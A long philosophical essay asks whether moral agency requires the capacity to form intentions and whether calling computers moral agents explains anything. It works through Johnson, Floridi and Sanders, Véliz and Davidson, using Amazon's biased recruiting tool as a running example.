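# Does moral agency require intentions, and does calling a computer moral explain anything?

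## What do intention, intentionality and moral agency mean?

A moral agent, in the usual philosophical sense, is a being whose acts people can judge right or wrong and who can be answerable for them. An ordinary adult is a moral agent, a falling rock is not, and whether a computer can be one is disputed. Many philosophers hold that a moral agent must be able to form intentions, that is, to aim at something or decide to do it, and conclude that computers do not qualify. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, and J. W. Sanders, a computer scientist, argued in papers from 2001 and 2004 that artificial systems need not meet this requirement, and that a program can be a moral agent without having a mind.

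Other critics, Fritz, Brandt and colleagues, argued in *Moral agency without responsibility?* (2020) that calling a computer "moral" neither improves our description of how it works nor helps us decide who is responsible for what it does. They were replying to Floridi and two other theorists of technology. Floridi and Sanders are in a minority, at least if "moral agent" is meant in its usual sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, revised 2023), most philosophers agree that present computers are not moral agents in any sense that would make them morally responsible.

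### A program that marked down women

Amazon's experimental recruitment program is a useful example because its output looks plainly unfair and nobody seems to have wanted it. Dastin (2018) based his Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, on accounts from people familiar with the project, who spoke anonymously.

In 2014 an Amazon team in Edinburgh began work on the software. They built 500 statistical models, each for a particular kind of job and location, and trained each one to recognise some 50,000 terms found in CVs the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. The program gave applicants between one and five stars. By 2015 the company had realised that the program's ratings for software developers and other technical staff were not gender-neutral. The program marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's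 chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. The models gave little weight to skills that most technical applicants listed, such as writing code, and more weight to verbs like "executed" and "captured", which are more common on male engineers' CVs.

Amazon edited the programs to treat those terms neutrally, but they could still sort people in other discriminatory ways. By the start of 2017 it had disbanded the team, partly because of the bias and partly because the program recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs. Dastin's sources described the results as close to random. They said that recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at the output. The evidence that the scores were skewed is fairly good, though it comes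 from anonymous sources, and there is no evidence either way on whether any woman lost a job because of them.

Dastin opens the report by writing that the engine "did not like women". Most readers will take that as a figure of speech. Taken literally, it attributes a dislike to the software, and a dislike is a state of mind directed at somebody. Philosophers call that directedness "intentionality", which is easy to confuse with "intention" because the words look so similar.

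### Being about something and aiming at something

*Intentionality* is the property of being about or directed at something. Speaks's encyclopedia article *Intentionality* (2007) gives the examples of a belief about the weather in South Bend, Indiana, which is about that city, and a map of its streets, which is about the streets. The term goes back to the Latin *tendere*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains it by comparing the mind to a bow whose arrows can point at different targets. Its modern use dates from the Austrian-German philosopher Franz Brentano, who claimed in 1874 that all mental phenomena, and no physical ones, have intentionality.

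An *intention* is much more specific. It is a state of aiming to do something, or of having decided to do it. It is one *intentional state* among many, since beliefs, hopes, desires and hatreds are also about something. According to the same encyclopedia, intentions differ from these other states in the distinctive part they play in bringing about action.

A state of mind can therefore have intentionality without being an intention. Someone lying in bed who believes that it is raining has a belief about the weather, but need not be planning anything. A thing with no mind can also have intentionality. The needle of a fuel gauge, another of Speaks's examples, is about the amount of petrol in the tank, but it is not trying to inform anybody. Every intention, however, has intentionality, because a person who intends must intend something.

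The fuel gauge seems to be a counterexample to Brentano's view, since it is about something but is not a mental state. Speaks thinks the best reply is to distinguish original from derived intentionality. Intentionality is *derived* when other intentional states explain it. The needle is about petrol only because engineers built the gauge for that purpose and drivers read it that way, just as a road sign gets its meaning from the people who put it up and obey it. Intentionality is *original* when no other intentional state explains it, and a defender of Brentano can say that only minds have this kind. By this distinction, the three stars beside an applicant's name were about the applicant in the derived sense, because Amazon's staff designed them as a rating and recruiters could read them as one.

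Writers on both sides of the dispute over computers blur the difference between intention and intentionality. Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology who defends the intention requirement, distinguishes them explicitly in *Computer systems* (2006) when she argues that computers "have intentionality" but lack what she calls "intendings to act". Elsewhere in the article, she sometimes uses "intentional" to mean "done on purpose", as when she writes that people intentionally create and deploy computers, and sometimes to mean "about something", as when she groups beliefs and desires with "other intentional states". The Stanford entry on computing reports her view as being that computers are not intentional but do have intentionality, which a newcomer could read as a contradiction.

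Their opponents also blur the distinction. *Do others mind?*, which criticizes the traditional requirement, calls an account "intentional" if it requires a moral agent to have internal mental states of any kind. Floridi's abstract for *Artificial agents and their moral nature* likewise proposes moral agents that need not have "free will, mental states or responsibility", and does not single out intentions.

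The slide matters because readers can mistake an argument about one for an argument about the other. Moral agents might still need intentions even if a critic shows that they could do without hopes or pains. Zeal for computers leads to a similar mistake, since showing that a computer's internal states are about the world does not alone show that it is any closer to having intentions than a fuel gauge is. The claim that a moral agent must be intentional is close to trivial if derived aboutness is enough, but demanding if the agent must be able to aim and decide. Johnson defends the demanding version.

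### Agents, moral agents and moral patients

In philosophy, an *agent* is a being that can act, and acting is more than having effects. Himma, in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, counts people and dogs as agents but not trees, since a tree grows leaves without performing any act. Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, gives the usual criterion that a mental state such as a desire or a decision must produce the behaviour, so a cat can be an agent but a plant cannot. He adds that a speed bump makes drivers slow down, and one might say that a planner delegated an intention to it, but the bump itself has no intention or other mental state.

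Johnson also notes a looser sense in which an agent is any person or machine that performs a task for somebody. Estate agents and booking software are both agents in this sense, and so was Amazon's program, which sorted CVs for recruiters. Calling something an agent in this way implies nothing about minds or morals, and much of what people say about "artificial agents" requires only this looser sense.

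Coeckelbergh, summarising Himma, says that a *moral agent* must also be able to choose its acts freely and know right from wrong, and that both require consciousness. A dog can act but lacks at least the knowledge of right and wrong, so most philosophers call it an agent but not a moral agent. It is uncertain whether even all humans qualify, and Coeckelbergh asks about very young children and offenders diagnosed as psychopathic. Floridi and Sanders hold that a moral agent's acts can be good or evil but that the agent need not be answerable for them.

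The counterpart of the moral agent is the *moral patient*, a being that others can wrong or benefit. Johnson describes the patient as a recipient that an action can harm or help. Adults are both agents and patients, while a newborn baby is only a patient. In the recruitment case, the patients are the women whose CVs the program marked down. Whether a computer could be a moral patient is a separate question, since a person can call a program a moral agent without thinking that switching it off wrongs it.

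### What "responsible" can mean

A storm is responsible for a flood in the sense that it caused the flood. This is *causal responsibility*, and it implies no blame. Amazon's program was causally responsible for the low scores, together with the people who built it and the decade of CVs they fed into it.

*Moral responsibility* means being a fit target of blame or praise. Philosophers disagree about what it requires, but the Stanford entry on computing finds three conditions in most accounts. The person must be causally connected to the outcome, must have been able to know and consider the likely consequences, and must have been free to act otherwise. Nobody seriously proposes that the recruitment program met the last two. Its makers might have, since they had some control over the training data, and one can at least ask whether they should have foreseen what a model would learn from ten years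 of mostly male CVs.

Someone can deserve blame for harm they did not intend. The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* gives the example of a drunk driver who injures someone by accident. The driver did not intend the injury, but ordinarily did intend to drink and then to drive, and could have foreseen the danger. Johnson's remark that people are not responsible for behaviour they did not intend should therefore be read with care. The claim that a moral agent must be *able* to form intentions is different from the claim that agents are to blame only for harm they intended, and nearly everyone who accepts the first rejects the second.

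Floridi and Sanders use *accountability* more narrowly than ordinary English, where it is close to moral responsibility. For them, an agent is accountable when it is the source of a good or bad outcome and so open to correction, without being blameworthy. They use dogs as their model. A search-and-rescue dog may save a life and another dog may wreck the furniture, and people train or punish dogs accordingly without holding them morally responsible. For software, correction means modification or deletion. Amazon did both, first editing the program and then abandoning it, so the case fits their definition. But "holding the program accountable" here may describe nothing more than repairing a faulty tool and then giving up on it.

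*Legal liability* is exposure to a penalty or a claim for damages under some body of law, and a person can be legally liable without being morally to blame, or the reverse. The Stanford entry describes an Italian trial over a video that students had uploaded to YouTube, showing them assaulting a disabled person. Google, which owned the site, removed the video two months later at the request of the police, but the court still convicted three Google executives of violating data protection law. An appeal court later acquitted them. Critics of the first verdict said that a platform could not realistically approve every upload, while its defenders thought it immoral for a company to profit from the service and escape liability for the damage. Critics of automated hiring told Dastin that suing an employer over it could be exceedingly difficult, since applicants might never learn that a program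 had scored them.

### Two questions

The dispute over computers involves two questions that are easily confused. The first is whether a being without intentions can be a moral agent. The second is whether calling a machine a moral agent helps anyone understand it or decide who should answer for it.

Whether a mindless program can be a moral agent and whether it is useful to call it one look like a single question because the best-known authors either accept both claims or reject both. Floridi and Sanders say that a mindless program can be a moral agent, and that saying so is useful because people can then deal with a misbehaving program directly and will feel less pressure to hold some human responsible no matter what. Johnson says that computers cannot be moral agents because they lack intendings to act, and that calling them moral agents draws attention away from the people who design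 and use them.

But someone can find Floridi and Sanders's definition coherent, agree that the recruitment program satisfies it, and still side with Fritz and colleagues on the second question. That person could argue that calling the program a moral agent doesn't explain why the word "women's" lowered a score or help decide who at Amazon should answer for it. This complaint, the redundancy objection, does not depend on any view about minds.

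Coeckelbergh comes near the opposite mixture. He leaves open what robots really are, on the ground that nobody can inspect another's mental states anyway, and argues that people are justified in ascribing "virtual" moral agency to machines that appear sufficiently human. They already deal with one another, and with their pets, on the basis of appearances. Somebody could go one step further than he does, deny outright that such machines are moral agents, and keep the practice because it serves a purpose. (It would not help much with a program that hands out stars to CVs, which does not appear human at all.)

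Whether the two questions are separate depends on how one defines a moral agent. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist whose work the Stanford entry discusses, defines it as "something deemed responsible by a society for its actions". On her definition, a society's reasons for treating a machine as responsible directly affect whether it becomes a moral agent, so answering the second question largely answers the first. She thinks people may well be able to build machines with the relevant capacities, but sees no coherent reason to create artificial agents that would compete with human beings for moral standing. If moral agency instead depends on an ability, such as forming intentions, the usefulness of calling something a moral agent is no evidence that it has that ability.

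## Why would a moral agent need intentions?

A woman opens a window to air a stuffy room. In the next room, the wind blows a window open. Both rooms get colder, but only the woman has acted, and only she can sensibly be held accountable. A natural explanation is that she had an intention and the wind did not. This suggests that only a being with intentions can be a moral agent.

### Actions and mere events

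Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which set the terms of the modern debate, defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. In a passage quoted in O'Brien's *Actions and questions*, Anscombe says this is the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. The woman can answer "to air the room". A meteorologist could explain why the wind blew, but only by giving the causes of the gust, because the wind had no reasons.

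The question can also fail to apply to a person. Someone who replies "I did not know I was doing that" rejects it, and so does someone whose leg jerked as she was falling asleep. But answering "For no particular reason" is not a rejection, so a man who gives that answer about his doodling is still doodling intentionally.

One act can be intentional under one description and not under another. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, the philosopher Donald Davidson (2001) imagines flipping a switch, turning on the light, illuminating the room and, without knowing it, alerting a prowler. He has done one thing, which can be described in all four ways, but he did not alert the prowler intentionally.

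In a 1971 paper, he used this point to say what an action is. A person is the agent of an event if he did it intentionally under some description. Suppose he empties a cup of coffee on purpose, thinking it holds tea. Spilling the coffee is his action, though he never meant to spill coffee. If the coffee spills because somebody jiggles his hand, the spilling isn't his action. Even a miscalculation is an action by this criterion, because it is a calculation and he meant to calculate, though nobody can mean to miscalculate.

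A simple argument supports the claim that moral agency requires intentions. Judgements of right and wrong apply to actions, and an event is an action only if somebody did it intentionally under some description. A being that cannot intend anything therefore never acts, so it does nothing that anyone could judge right or wrong.

The argument has two strengths. It explains why a flood that kills a hundred people is no crime, even though it is as bad as a massacre. It also requires only that the agent intended something, not that he intended the harm or had morality in mind.

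### Are reasons causes?

Philosophers disagree about what an intention adds to a movement. Anscombe thought that calling an action intentional does not mention any extra feature it has at the time. She thought the word belongs to a way of describing events, and that a motive is not a cause. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers in the early 1960s were convinced that reasons could not cause anything. They thought that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not name a cause of the kneeling. Davidson did more than anyone else to persuade them that reasons can be causes.

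Davidson analysed a reason as a favourable attitude towards some kind of action, paired with a belief that a particular action is of that kind. Suppose a woman wants fresh air and believes that opening the window will let some in, but she opens it because she wants to overhear a quarrel in the street. Her wish for fresh air still gives her a reason to open the window, but it is not the reason why she did. Davidson argued that the word "because" marks this difference, and that we can best make sense of it by saying that the second reason caused the action and the first did not.

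One objection to the idea that reasons cause actions was that a reason only redescribes the action, whereas a cause must be separate from its effect. Davidson answered that people often describe an event by its cause, as when they call an injury a burn. Another objection was that causes require laws, and no law predicts when a person who wants fresh air will open a window. Davidson pointed out that one can see a rock break a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows.

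These answers seem right, but they only remove objections to the causal view. The argument for it rests on the word "because", and Davidson offered it as the best account "failing a satisfactory alternative". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the causal view as still dominant, though some philosophers hold that acting with an intention involves a purpose that causal accounts leave out. Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, proposes a different account of how reasons explain actions, partly because she thinks Davidson's makes it hard to see what role the agent's own reasons play.

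The argument that moral agency requires intentions holds on both Anscombe's and Davidson's accounts, because they agree that an agent must be able to act for reasons. They differ over where to look for an intention. On Davidson's view, we should look at what goes on inside a being and what that causes, while on Anscombe's, it is a mistake to search for something inner, and we should ask whether the question "Why?" applies to what the being does.

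Johnson's argument about computers depends on something like the causal view, and on intending being a state distinct from belief and desire. Davidson's change of mind on the second point helps Johnson. In 1963 he denied that "the intention with which" someone acted referred to any state. By 1978 he thought that intending was the basic notion, on which acting intentionally and acting with an intention both depend, and that this partly undermined his earlier denial.

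### Johnson's five conditions

Johnson takes her conditions for action from an account she had written with T. M. Powers, and presents them as the standard view:

1. The agent has an internal state made up of beliefs, desires and other mental states, one of which must be an intending to act.
2. There is an outward, bodily event.
3. The internal state causes the outward event, which is rationally directed at some state of the world.
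4. The outward event has an effect.
5. The effect is on a moral patient.

The last condition is odd, at least if the list is meant to define action. A sniper who misses has harmed nobody, but he has still acted, and wrongly. This oddity doesn't matter much here, because Johnson thinks computers can meet every condition except the first.

She accepts that computers meet the other conditions. A computer's outward events are changes to the pixels on a screen, sounds, and changes in other machines. Its internal states cause these events and are directed at producing them. The events can affect people, for instance when a signal turns off a life-support machine. Amazon's recruitment program fits this description, since its calculations produced the stars beside an applicant's name, and a low rating could have kept her from getting an interview.

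Johnson argues that a computer can have a real "inside" even though all of its states are physical, because a person's brain states are physical too, and we distinguish internal from outward events in computers roughly as we do in people.

The remaining requirement is an internal state of the right kind. The state must be mental, and it must include an intending to act. Johnson thinks that computers meet neither condition. People can talk *as if* a computer had mental states, but in her view this stretches the word "mental" and leaves them with a less clear idea of moral agency than they started with. Most of the debate has been about whether computers' states are mental, but Johnson puts more weight on intending. She says that computers would still lack it even if someone persuaded her to call their states mental.

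Johnson's example is a shooting. John believes that Mary is about to do something reprehensible and wants to stop her. He sees a gun, picks it up, aims and pulls the trigger. Jack has the same beliefs and desires, and a gun within reach, but does nothing. Johnson says they differ because John formed an intending to act and Jack did not, and John's intending came from his freedom. She admits that this freedom makes human behaviour "somewhat mysterious", but says that morality and accountability make sense only because of it.

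The example does show that beliefs and desires do not by themselves determine what a person will do. Most people have wanted to do something, known how to do it, and not done it. This is a good reason to think a further step comes before action, and "intending" is a reasonable name for it.

It is much less clear that the further step has to come from a special kind of freedom. John may be more impulsive than Jack, or less used to stopping and thinking, and a difference like that would explain the shooting without such freedom. If Johnson stipulates that the two men are alike in every respect until John reaches for the gun, the difference between them looks like chance, and it is hard to see why John should deserve blame for it.

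### "Never" or "not known"?

Johnson considers the objection that some computers are free too. Her opponents cite neural networks, programs that learn from examples, as systems that are not deterministic, meaning that their present state and inputs do not fix what they will do next. She first replies that such machines are not free in the way that humans are. She then retreats to the more careful claim that we have no way of knowing whether their indeterminism resembles ours in the respect that matters morally. She says we know only that humans and machines have different physical make-ups.

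Yet her conclusion that computers "are not and can never be" autonomous, independent moral agents does not follow. If nobody can tell whether a machine's indeterminism is like a person's, nobody can tell that it is different, let alone that it always will be. Her argument supports at most the conclusion that we do not know whether a computer could form an intending of the morally relevant kind. We do not know this about other people either, since we cannot inspect their freedom.

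The words "autonomous, independent" suggest a second argument for "never". Johnson says that computers will always be products of human decisions, however independently they come to behave, and that a program which learns still learns as somebody programmed it to. When it does harm, it therefore acts together with its designer and its user, and never alone. This is a serious point about who else is involved, but it has nothing to do with intending. Nor is it obvious why having been made by someone should rule out having intentions, given how much of a child's character comes from parents and teachers. (A programmer usually has far more control than a parent does, so the comparison is not exact.)

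As long as there's no good evidence that a machine can intend anything, we shouldn't treat it as though it could. The gap between "never" and "not known" still matters in practice, because new evidence could change a policy based on "not known" but not one based on "never".

A compatibilist, someone who thinks that free will is consistent with determinism, would say that Johnson was wrong about what makes an act free. On this view, John acts freely if he pulls the trigger for his own reasons and nobody forces him to, even if earlier states of his brain fixed the outcome. Davidson argues similarly against A. I. Melden, who had claimed that if desires caused our conduct, we would be helpless victims of whatever happened inside us. Davidson replies that a person's reasons can be causes without any further agent producing them, and that an action is free and intentional *because* it has causes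 of this kind. In a later paper he concluded that freedom to act is a causal power, but that nobody can define it without mentioning intention.

A compatibilist can therefore accept that moral agents must be able to form intentions without accepting that this ability is mysterious. On this view, a machine's moral agency depends on whether it has reasons of its own, regardless of whether chance plays any part in its workings. This removes Johnson's ground for saying that computers can never be moral agents. It doesn't help her opponents either, since adding a random number generator to the recruitment program would not have made it any freer. A compatibilist could consistently agree with her that the computers of 2006 were not moral agents but disagree about why.

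### Véliz on pleasure and pain

Carissa Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, also denies that present-day computers are moral agents, but she sets free will aside as a metaphysical question we can leave open for practical purposes. She starts from the zombie of the philosophy of mind, an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human and behaves exactly like one but has no experiences. A *moral* zombie gives to charity and betrays its friends much as people do, but feels neither pleasure nor guilt about it. Véliz thinks algorithms are already a little like this. They help decide whom to hire and whom to jail, and as far as anyone can tell they feel nothing.

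Véliz argues that a moral zombie could not be a moral agent, because a moral agent must be able to respond to reasons and must be answerable to others for how it treats them. Suppose a woman tells a zombie that it is standing on her foot and hurting her, and it steps off. Véliz doubts that it has responded to the woman's reason, because it has never felt pain and so does not understand what she is complaining about.

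In the same way, a robot that offers to carry someone's shopping is following an instruction. It has no idea what aching arms are like and does not want to relieve them. Véliz thinks a being that has never felt anything cannot value anything, and so cannot act for moral reasons. She does not think a moral agent must have felt every kind of pain, since a person who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour.

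She supports this with the example of a programmer who wants a machine to avoid causing suffering and, as a proxy, tells it not to make people cry. The machine would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer can add an exception for vaccinations, but there will be other cases that nobody foresaw. This argument is weaker than the one about the foot because it fits hand-written rules better than programs that learn from examples, and because it is about how well a machine behaves, when a moral zombie by definition behaves as well as we do.

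Véliz also has to account for psychopaths, who feel pleasure and pain but, on the view she accepts, are not full moral agents. She answers that the capacity to feel is necessary but not sufficient for moral agency. Guilt and compassion may also be necessary, and nobody could have those without being able to feel. She mentions evidence that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous. This correlation is suggestive, but everyone in it can feel something. Nobody can check her claim directly, because there are no human beings who feel nothing and otherwise function normally.

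Johnson objects that a computer cannot decide, while Véliz objects that nothing matters to it. Her objection comes close to Johnson's when she writes that algorithms have no intentions and explains that they do not feel ill will or contempt. But a person can intend to catch a train without feeling much about it. In the same passage Véliz also says that algorithms could not have acted otherwise, which is again a point about free will.

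In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues against Véliz and others that a being without any felt experience could still act intentionally. Her reason is that there is nothing it feels like to believe that Switzerland is a country, to want a marker in order to write on a whiteboard, or to intend to raise one's arm. She also argues that such a being could have moral understanding.

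Her examples all involve conscious people, however. Even if a person who feels a great deal can have some beliefs and intentions that she doesn't feel, it doesn't follow that a being that feels nothing can have any. Semler gets better support from the leading theories of belief, which define belief by what it represents or by its role in behaviour, and do not mention feeling. Anyone who accepts one of these theories has good reason to think that a being could have intentions without feeling anything. Véliz could concede this and still insist that such a being does not understand why hurting people is wrong.

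Barrow (2022) notes in *Moral Zombies*, a summary of her paper, that she relies on David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally. Someone who rejects Hume's view could say that the zombie steps off because it recognises that the woman has a claim not to be trodden on, and that this recognition is all the moral understanding it needs.

Barrow also objects that nobody can observe from outside whether a thing feels, which is a problem if liability depends on it. Véliz replies that nobody can prove that rocks feel nothing either, and that the burden of proof lies with those who think that algorithms feel. Barrow responds that algorithms affect people's lives in ways that rocks do not, so a mistake about algorithms would matter more. This seems to show that Véliz's condition is hard to apply, not that it is false. Véliz, unlike Johnson, does not say "never". She allows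 that machines might one day feel, perhaps if they had bodies like ours.

### Blame for what nobody intended

The hardest cases for the intention requirement involve people, because we blame one another for many things nobody intended. In an easily adapted example from Anscombe, a man is pumping water into the tank that supplies a house, and somebody has poisoned the source. If you ask him why he is moving his arm up and down, he will say that he is pumping water. If you ask why he is doing that, he will say, in the Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, that he is replenishing the supply. If he knows about the poison and wants the inhabitants dead, he can add that he is poisoning them.

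Anscombe also considers a man who knows about the poison but says he didn't care and was only doing his job. By her test this answer does not make the poisoning intentional, but few people would think any better of him for that.

Now suppose the man knows nothing about the poison, but his job includes testing the water every morning. Today he is distracted by a row he had at breakfast, and he forgets. The family falls ill. Most people would blame him, though much less than they would blame a poisoner. He did not intend to hurt anybody or to skip the test. The University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe’s Intention* explains that responsibility can depend on what people should have known about what they were doing, as well as on what they knew. The man should have known about the poison, because the test would have revealed it.

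A defender of the requirement can answer with Davidson's point about mistakes. The man pumped the water intentionally, and pumping it was the same act as poisoning the family, so the poisoning was his action even though he did not intend it under that description. This answer works for this version of the story.

Judgements of right and wrong do not apply only to intentional actions and what follows from them, so the simple argument for requiring intentions is wrong as it stands. For example, a man whose only task is to test the water a colleague pumps might forget and go on reading the paper. He is reading intentionally, but nobody blames him for reading. Hornsby (1998), in *Philosophy of action applied to ethics and law*, points out that people hold someone responsible in such cases although nothing he did or failed to do was intentional, and that legal negligence supplies examples.

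Perhaps the blame belongs to an earlier choice. The drunk driver chose to drink, and the man may have chosen to ignore a checklist that his employer gave him. This is often true of forgetful people, but a careful man with a good record can also simply forget. The defender then has to say either that the man is blameless or that he can be to blame without having made an earlier bad choice. Opinions differ about which answer is right, and both are hard to accept.

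A better reply is that the forgetful man can form intentions, even though he did not intend this particular wrong, and perhaps only a being that can form intentions could be negligent. If the house had an automatic sensor in place of the man, and it failed to detect the poison, the family might blame the manufacturer or whoever should have serviced it, but they would hardly accuse the sensor of negligence. It makes sense for them to tell the man "You should have tested the water" because he could have made testing the water his aim and carried it out.

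In discussing consciousness, Semler similarly distinguishes what it takes to exercise moral agency on some occasion from what it takes to have the capacity for it. She counts George Sher and Nomy Arpaly among the philosophers who deny that consciousness is necessary for moral agency. As she reads them, such philosophers often claim only that a person can exercise moral agency without being aware of, say, some morally important feature of the situation. They do not usually claim that a being with no consciousness could be a moral agent. In the same way, someone can do wrong through a lapse of memory without intending to, but we can't infer from this whether a being that never has intentions could be a moral agent.

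This reply shows that negligence is not a counterexample. Every negligent person anyone has blamed was also able to form intentions, so no such case can show that the ability is unnecessary. But for the same reason, these cases are poor evidence that the ability is required. The man differs from the sensor in many other ways: he can remember his instructions, understands what the test is for and knows what it is like to be ill. The comparison does not show which of these differences makes him a fit target of blame, though Véliz would choose his knowing what it is like to be ill.

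The most promising argument that moral agency requires intentions is about duties. A duty to test the water is a duty to do something. A being that could not take anything as its aim might happen to behave as the duty requires, as a working sensor does, but it could not set out to do its duty or decide to neglect it. If that is right, nothing can have duties unless it can form intentions. The argument doesn't work against someone who calls a thing a moral agent without supposing that it has duties or is answerable to anyone.

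## How can something be a moral agent without a mind?

The argument about duties assumes that a moral agent must be able to have duties. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, drop that assumption. They set aside whether a machine has mental states and consider only its observable behaviour. They call this approach "mind-less morality" and apply it to animals and organisations as well as software.

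They were partly trying to correct an imbalance. Environmental ethics had greatly enlarged the class of moral patients, but the class of moral agents had hardly grown. Business ethics had let companies in, though only because people make up a company. Floridi and Sanders wanted to be able to discuss harm that arises from many small interactions between people and programs, when no single person is its source. (In 2001, Floridi and Sanders, in *Artificial Evil*, had already described a hybrid kind of evil alongside the traditional moral and natural kinds.)

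### Levels of abstraction

A collector says a car has had only one owner, a mechanic says its engine isn't the original, and an insurer says its spare parts are expensive. In Floridi and Sanders's terms, each describes the car at a different *level of abstraction*.

A companion paper, *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (2004), defines a level of abstraction as a finite, non-empty set of *observables*. An observable is a variable with a fixed set of possible values, together with a statement of which feature of the thing being described the variable stands for. One observable with the values red, amber and green may be enough to describe a traffic light in Rome, but someone building the light would need a measure of wavelength instead.

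Leaving out features can make a thing look random. The same paper describes a spectator who sees a chessboard only along its files, the columns that run from one player to the other. A rook moving straight ahead seems to stay where it is, and captures seem to happen by chance. The players are following the ordinary rules, but the spectator is missing half the information.

Floridi and Sanders treat agency as relative to a level of abstraction, meaning a chosen set of observables. They think nobody can say whether something is an agent without first specifying those observables.

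### Three criteria for agency

At a very high level of abstraction, an agent is anything that brings about a change in its surroundings. Floridi and Sanders reject this level because a person and an earthquake look alike at it. They add three criteria, which an observer must apply using only the observables at the chosen level:

1. An agent is *interactive*: it and its environment can act on each other.
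2. It is *autonomous*: it can change its state without directly responding to anything outside it.
3. It is *adaptive*: its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

This kind of autonomy is much weaker than the kind Johnson denies to computers. According to the summary in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory* (Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri, 2026), even a pendulum is autonomous on this account, presumably because it keeps swinging by itself. A rock meets none of the criteria.

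Adaptability requires a change of rule, not just a change of state. A satnav that reroutes around a closed road changes its state but still follows the rule of taking the quickest route. It would be adaptive if experience changed how it picked routes. In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca gives the example of a self-driving car that reroutes around an obstacle and counts it as meeting all three criteria, which seems too generous.

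Floridi and Sanders's best example is Menace, a machine that Donald Michie built out of matchboxes and beads to play noughts and crosses. It has about 300 matchboxes, one for each position it can face, and the coloured beads in each box stand for the legal moves. For each move, the operator opens the box for the current position and takes out a bead at random. If Menace loses, the operator removes a bead for each move it made, which makes it less likely to repeat those moves. The operator replaces each bead played with two of the same colour after a draw and four after a win. After enough games, Menace never loses.

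Someone who watches a single game can see that Menace responds to its opponent, but not that it learns. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its play improve, so its rule for choosing moves appears to change, and at this level Menace is an agent. But an observer who can also see the boxes and the instructions sees that the rule never changes: take a bead at random from the right box, and adjust the beads after the game. Only the number of beads changes, and at this level the beads are part of Menace's state, so Menace is not adaptive and therefore not an agent.

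| System | What the observer can see | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Thirty seconds of video | No | No | No |
| Pendulum | Thirty seconds of video | No | Yes | No |
| Hospital thermostat | Patients' data, temperature, heater control | Yes | No | No |
| Menace | One game | Yes | Yes | No |
| Menace | Many games | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Menace | Many games, the boxes and the instructions | Yes | Yes | No |

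Some of Floridi and Sanders's other examples are less convincing. SmartPaint is a paint whose electrical properties change when vibrations could crack the structure underneath. At a level that includes both the vibrations and the paint's response, they count it as an agent because it adapts its state to the vibrations, but their own definition requires more than adapting a state.

Autonomy, too, can result from what the observer leaves out. They point out that if somebody records a car's speed but not the position of the accelerator, the car's acceleration to 60 miles an hour will seem to come from within the car.

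Figà-Talamanca objects that an octopus's tentacle would also count as an agent. About three fifths of the animal's nervous system is in its tentacles. When a tentacle fetches an object, its own nerves, not the brain, control where it bends. A severed tentacle keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. Yet a tentacle's movements make sense only as part of what the whole octopus is doing. Figà-Talamanca thinks the behaviour of AI systems likewise makes sense only in relation to the people who use them or the larger organisation around them.

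This is a good challenge to the claim that the three criteria are enough for agency, but it isn't decisive. A tentacle stores patterns of movement, but the octopus keeps its memories of what it has touched in its central brain, so the tentacle may not be adaptive in the required sense. Floridi and Sanders could also accept that the tentacle is an agent. They already count companies and people as agents, so they have no objection to one agent being inside another.

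### From agent to moral agent

Floridi and Sanders call an action *morally qualifiable* if it can cause moral good or evil. A moral agent is any agent capable of such an action. They leave open whether we should judge the action by its results or by the intentions behind it.

They don't define good and evil at this point. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri trace the account to Floridi's wider information ethics, in which everything that exists has some value as a bundle of information, and damaging anything is a kind of evil. Few people believe this, but people who don't can still use the definition, since everyone agrees that some outcomes are bad.

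Floridi and Sanders argue that machines can be moral agents by imagining two figures, H and W, seen through a security camera in a hospital. Both record a patient's condition, adjust the room temperature and change their methods as they find out which treatments work. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is a human being and the other is a machine, but the viewer can't tell which. They conclude that if the human being is a moral agent, so is the machine.

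But this shows only that the camera does not record the difference. A glass of water and a glass of vodka look the same on video, but only the water is safe for a child to drink. The argument works only if nothing the camera misses matters to moral agency, which someone like Johnson denies.

### Goals, intentions and freedom

Floridi and Sanders expect critics to object that observing a machine through a camera leaves something out. If critics say a goal is missing, they reply that the observer can add goal-directed behaviour to the level of abstraction and the machine will still qualify as a moral agent. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) would reject this reply, because they argue that current AI systems work within programmed objectives and that this is not true goal-directed behaviour. The two sides disagree about whether a goal must be the system's own, and it is hard to see how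 observation through a camera could settle that.

The more important objection is that a machine has no intentional states, and that a moral agent must mean or want to do what it does and be aware that it is doing it. Floridi and Sanders reply that such states would be nice to have but are not necessary. Their main reason is that requiring them presupposes privileged access to an agent's mind, which we can seldom count on in practice. They prefer to ask whether an agent, human or artificial, plays a part in the "moral game". Whether it means to play matters only later, when we ask whether it is morally responsible.

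Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri answer that mental states can matter even if they are hard to detect. Nobody feels another person's pain, but pain is central to our moral judgements. Goodwill, malice and commitment also make little sense without mental states. This seems right. A doctor who cannot tell whether a patient is in pain has a practical problem, which redefining pain as groaning would not solve.

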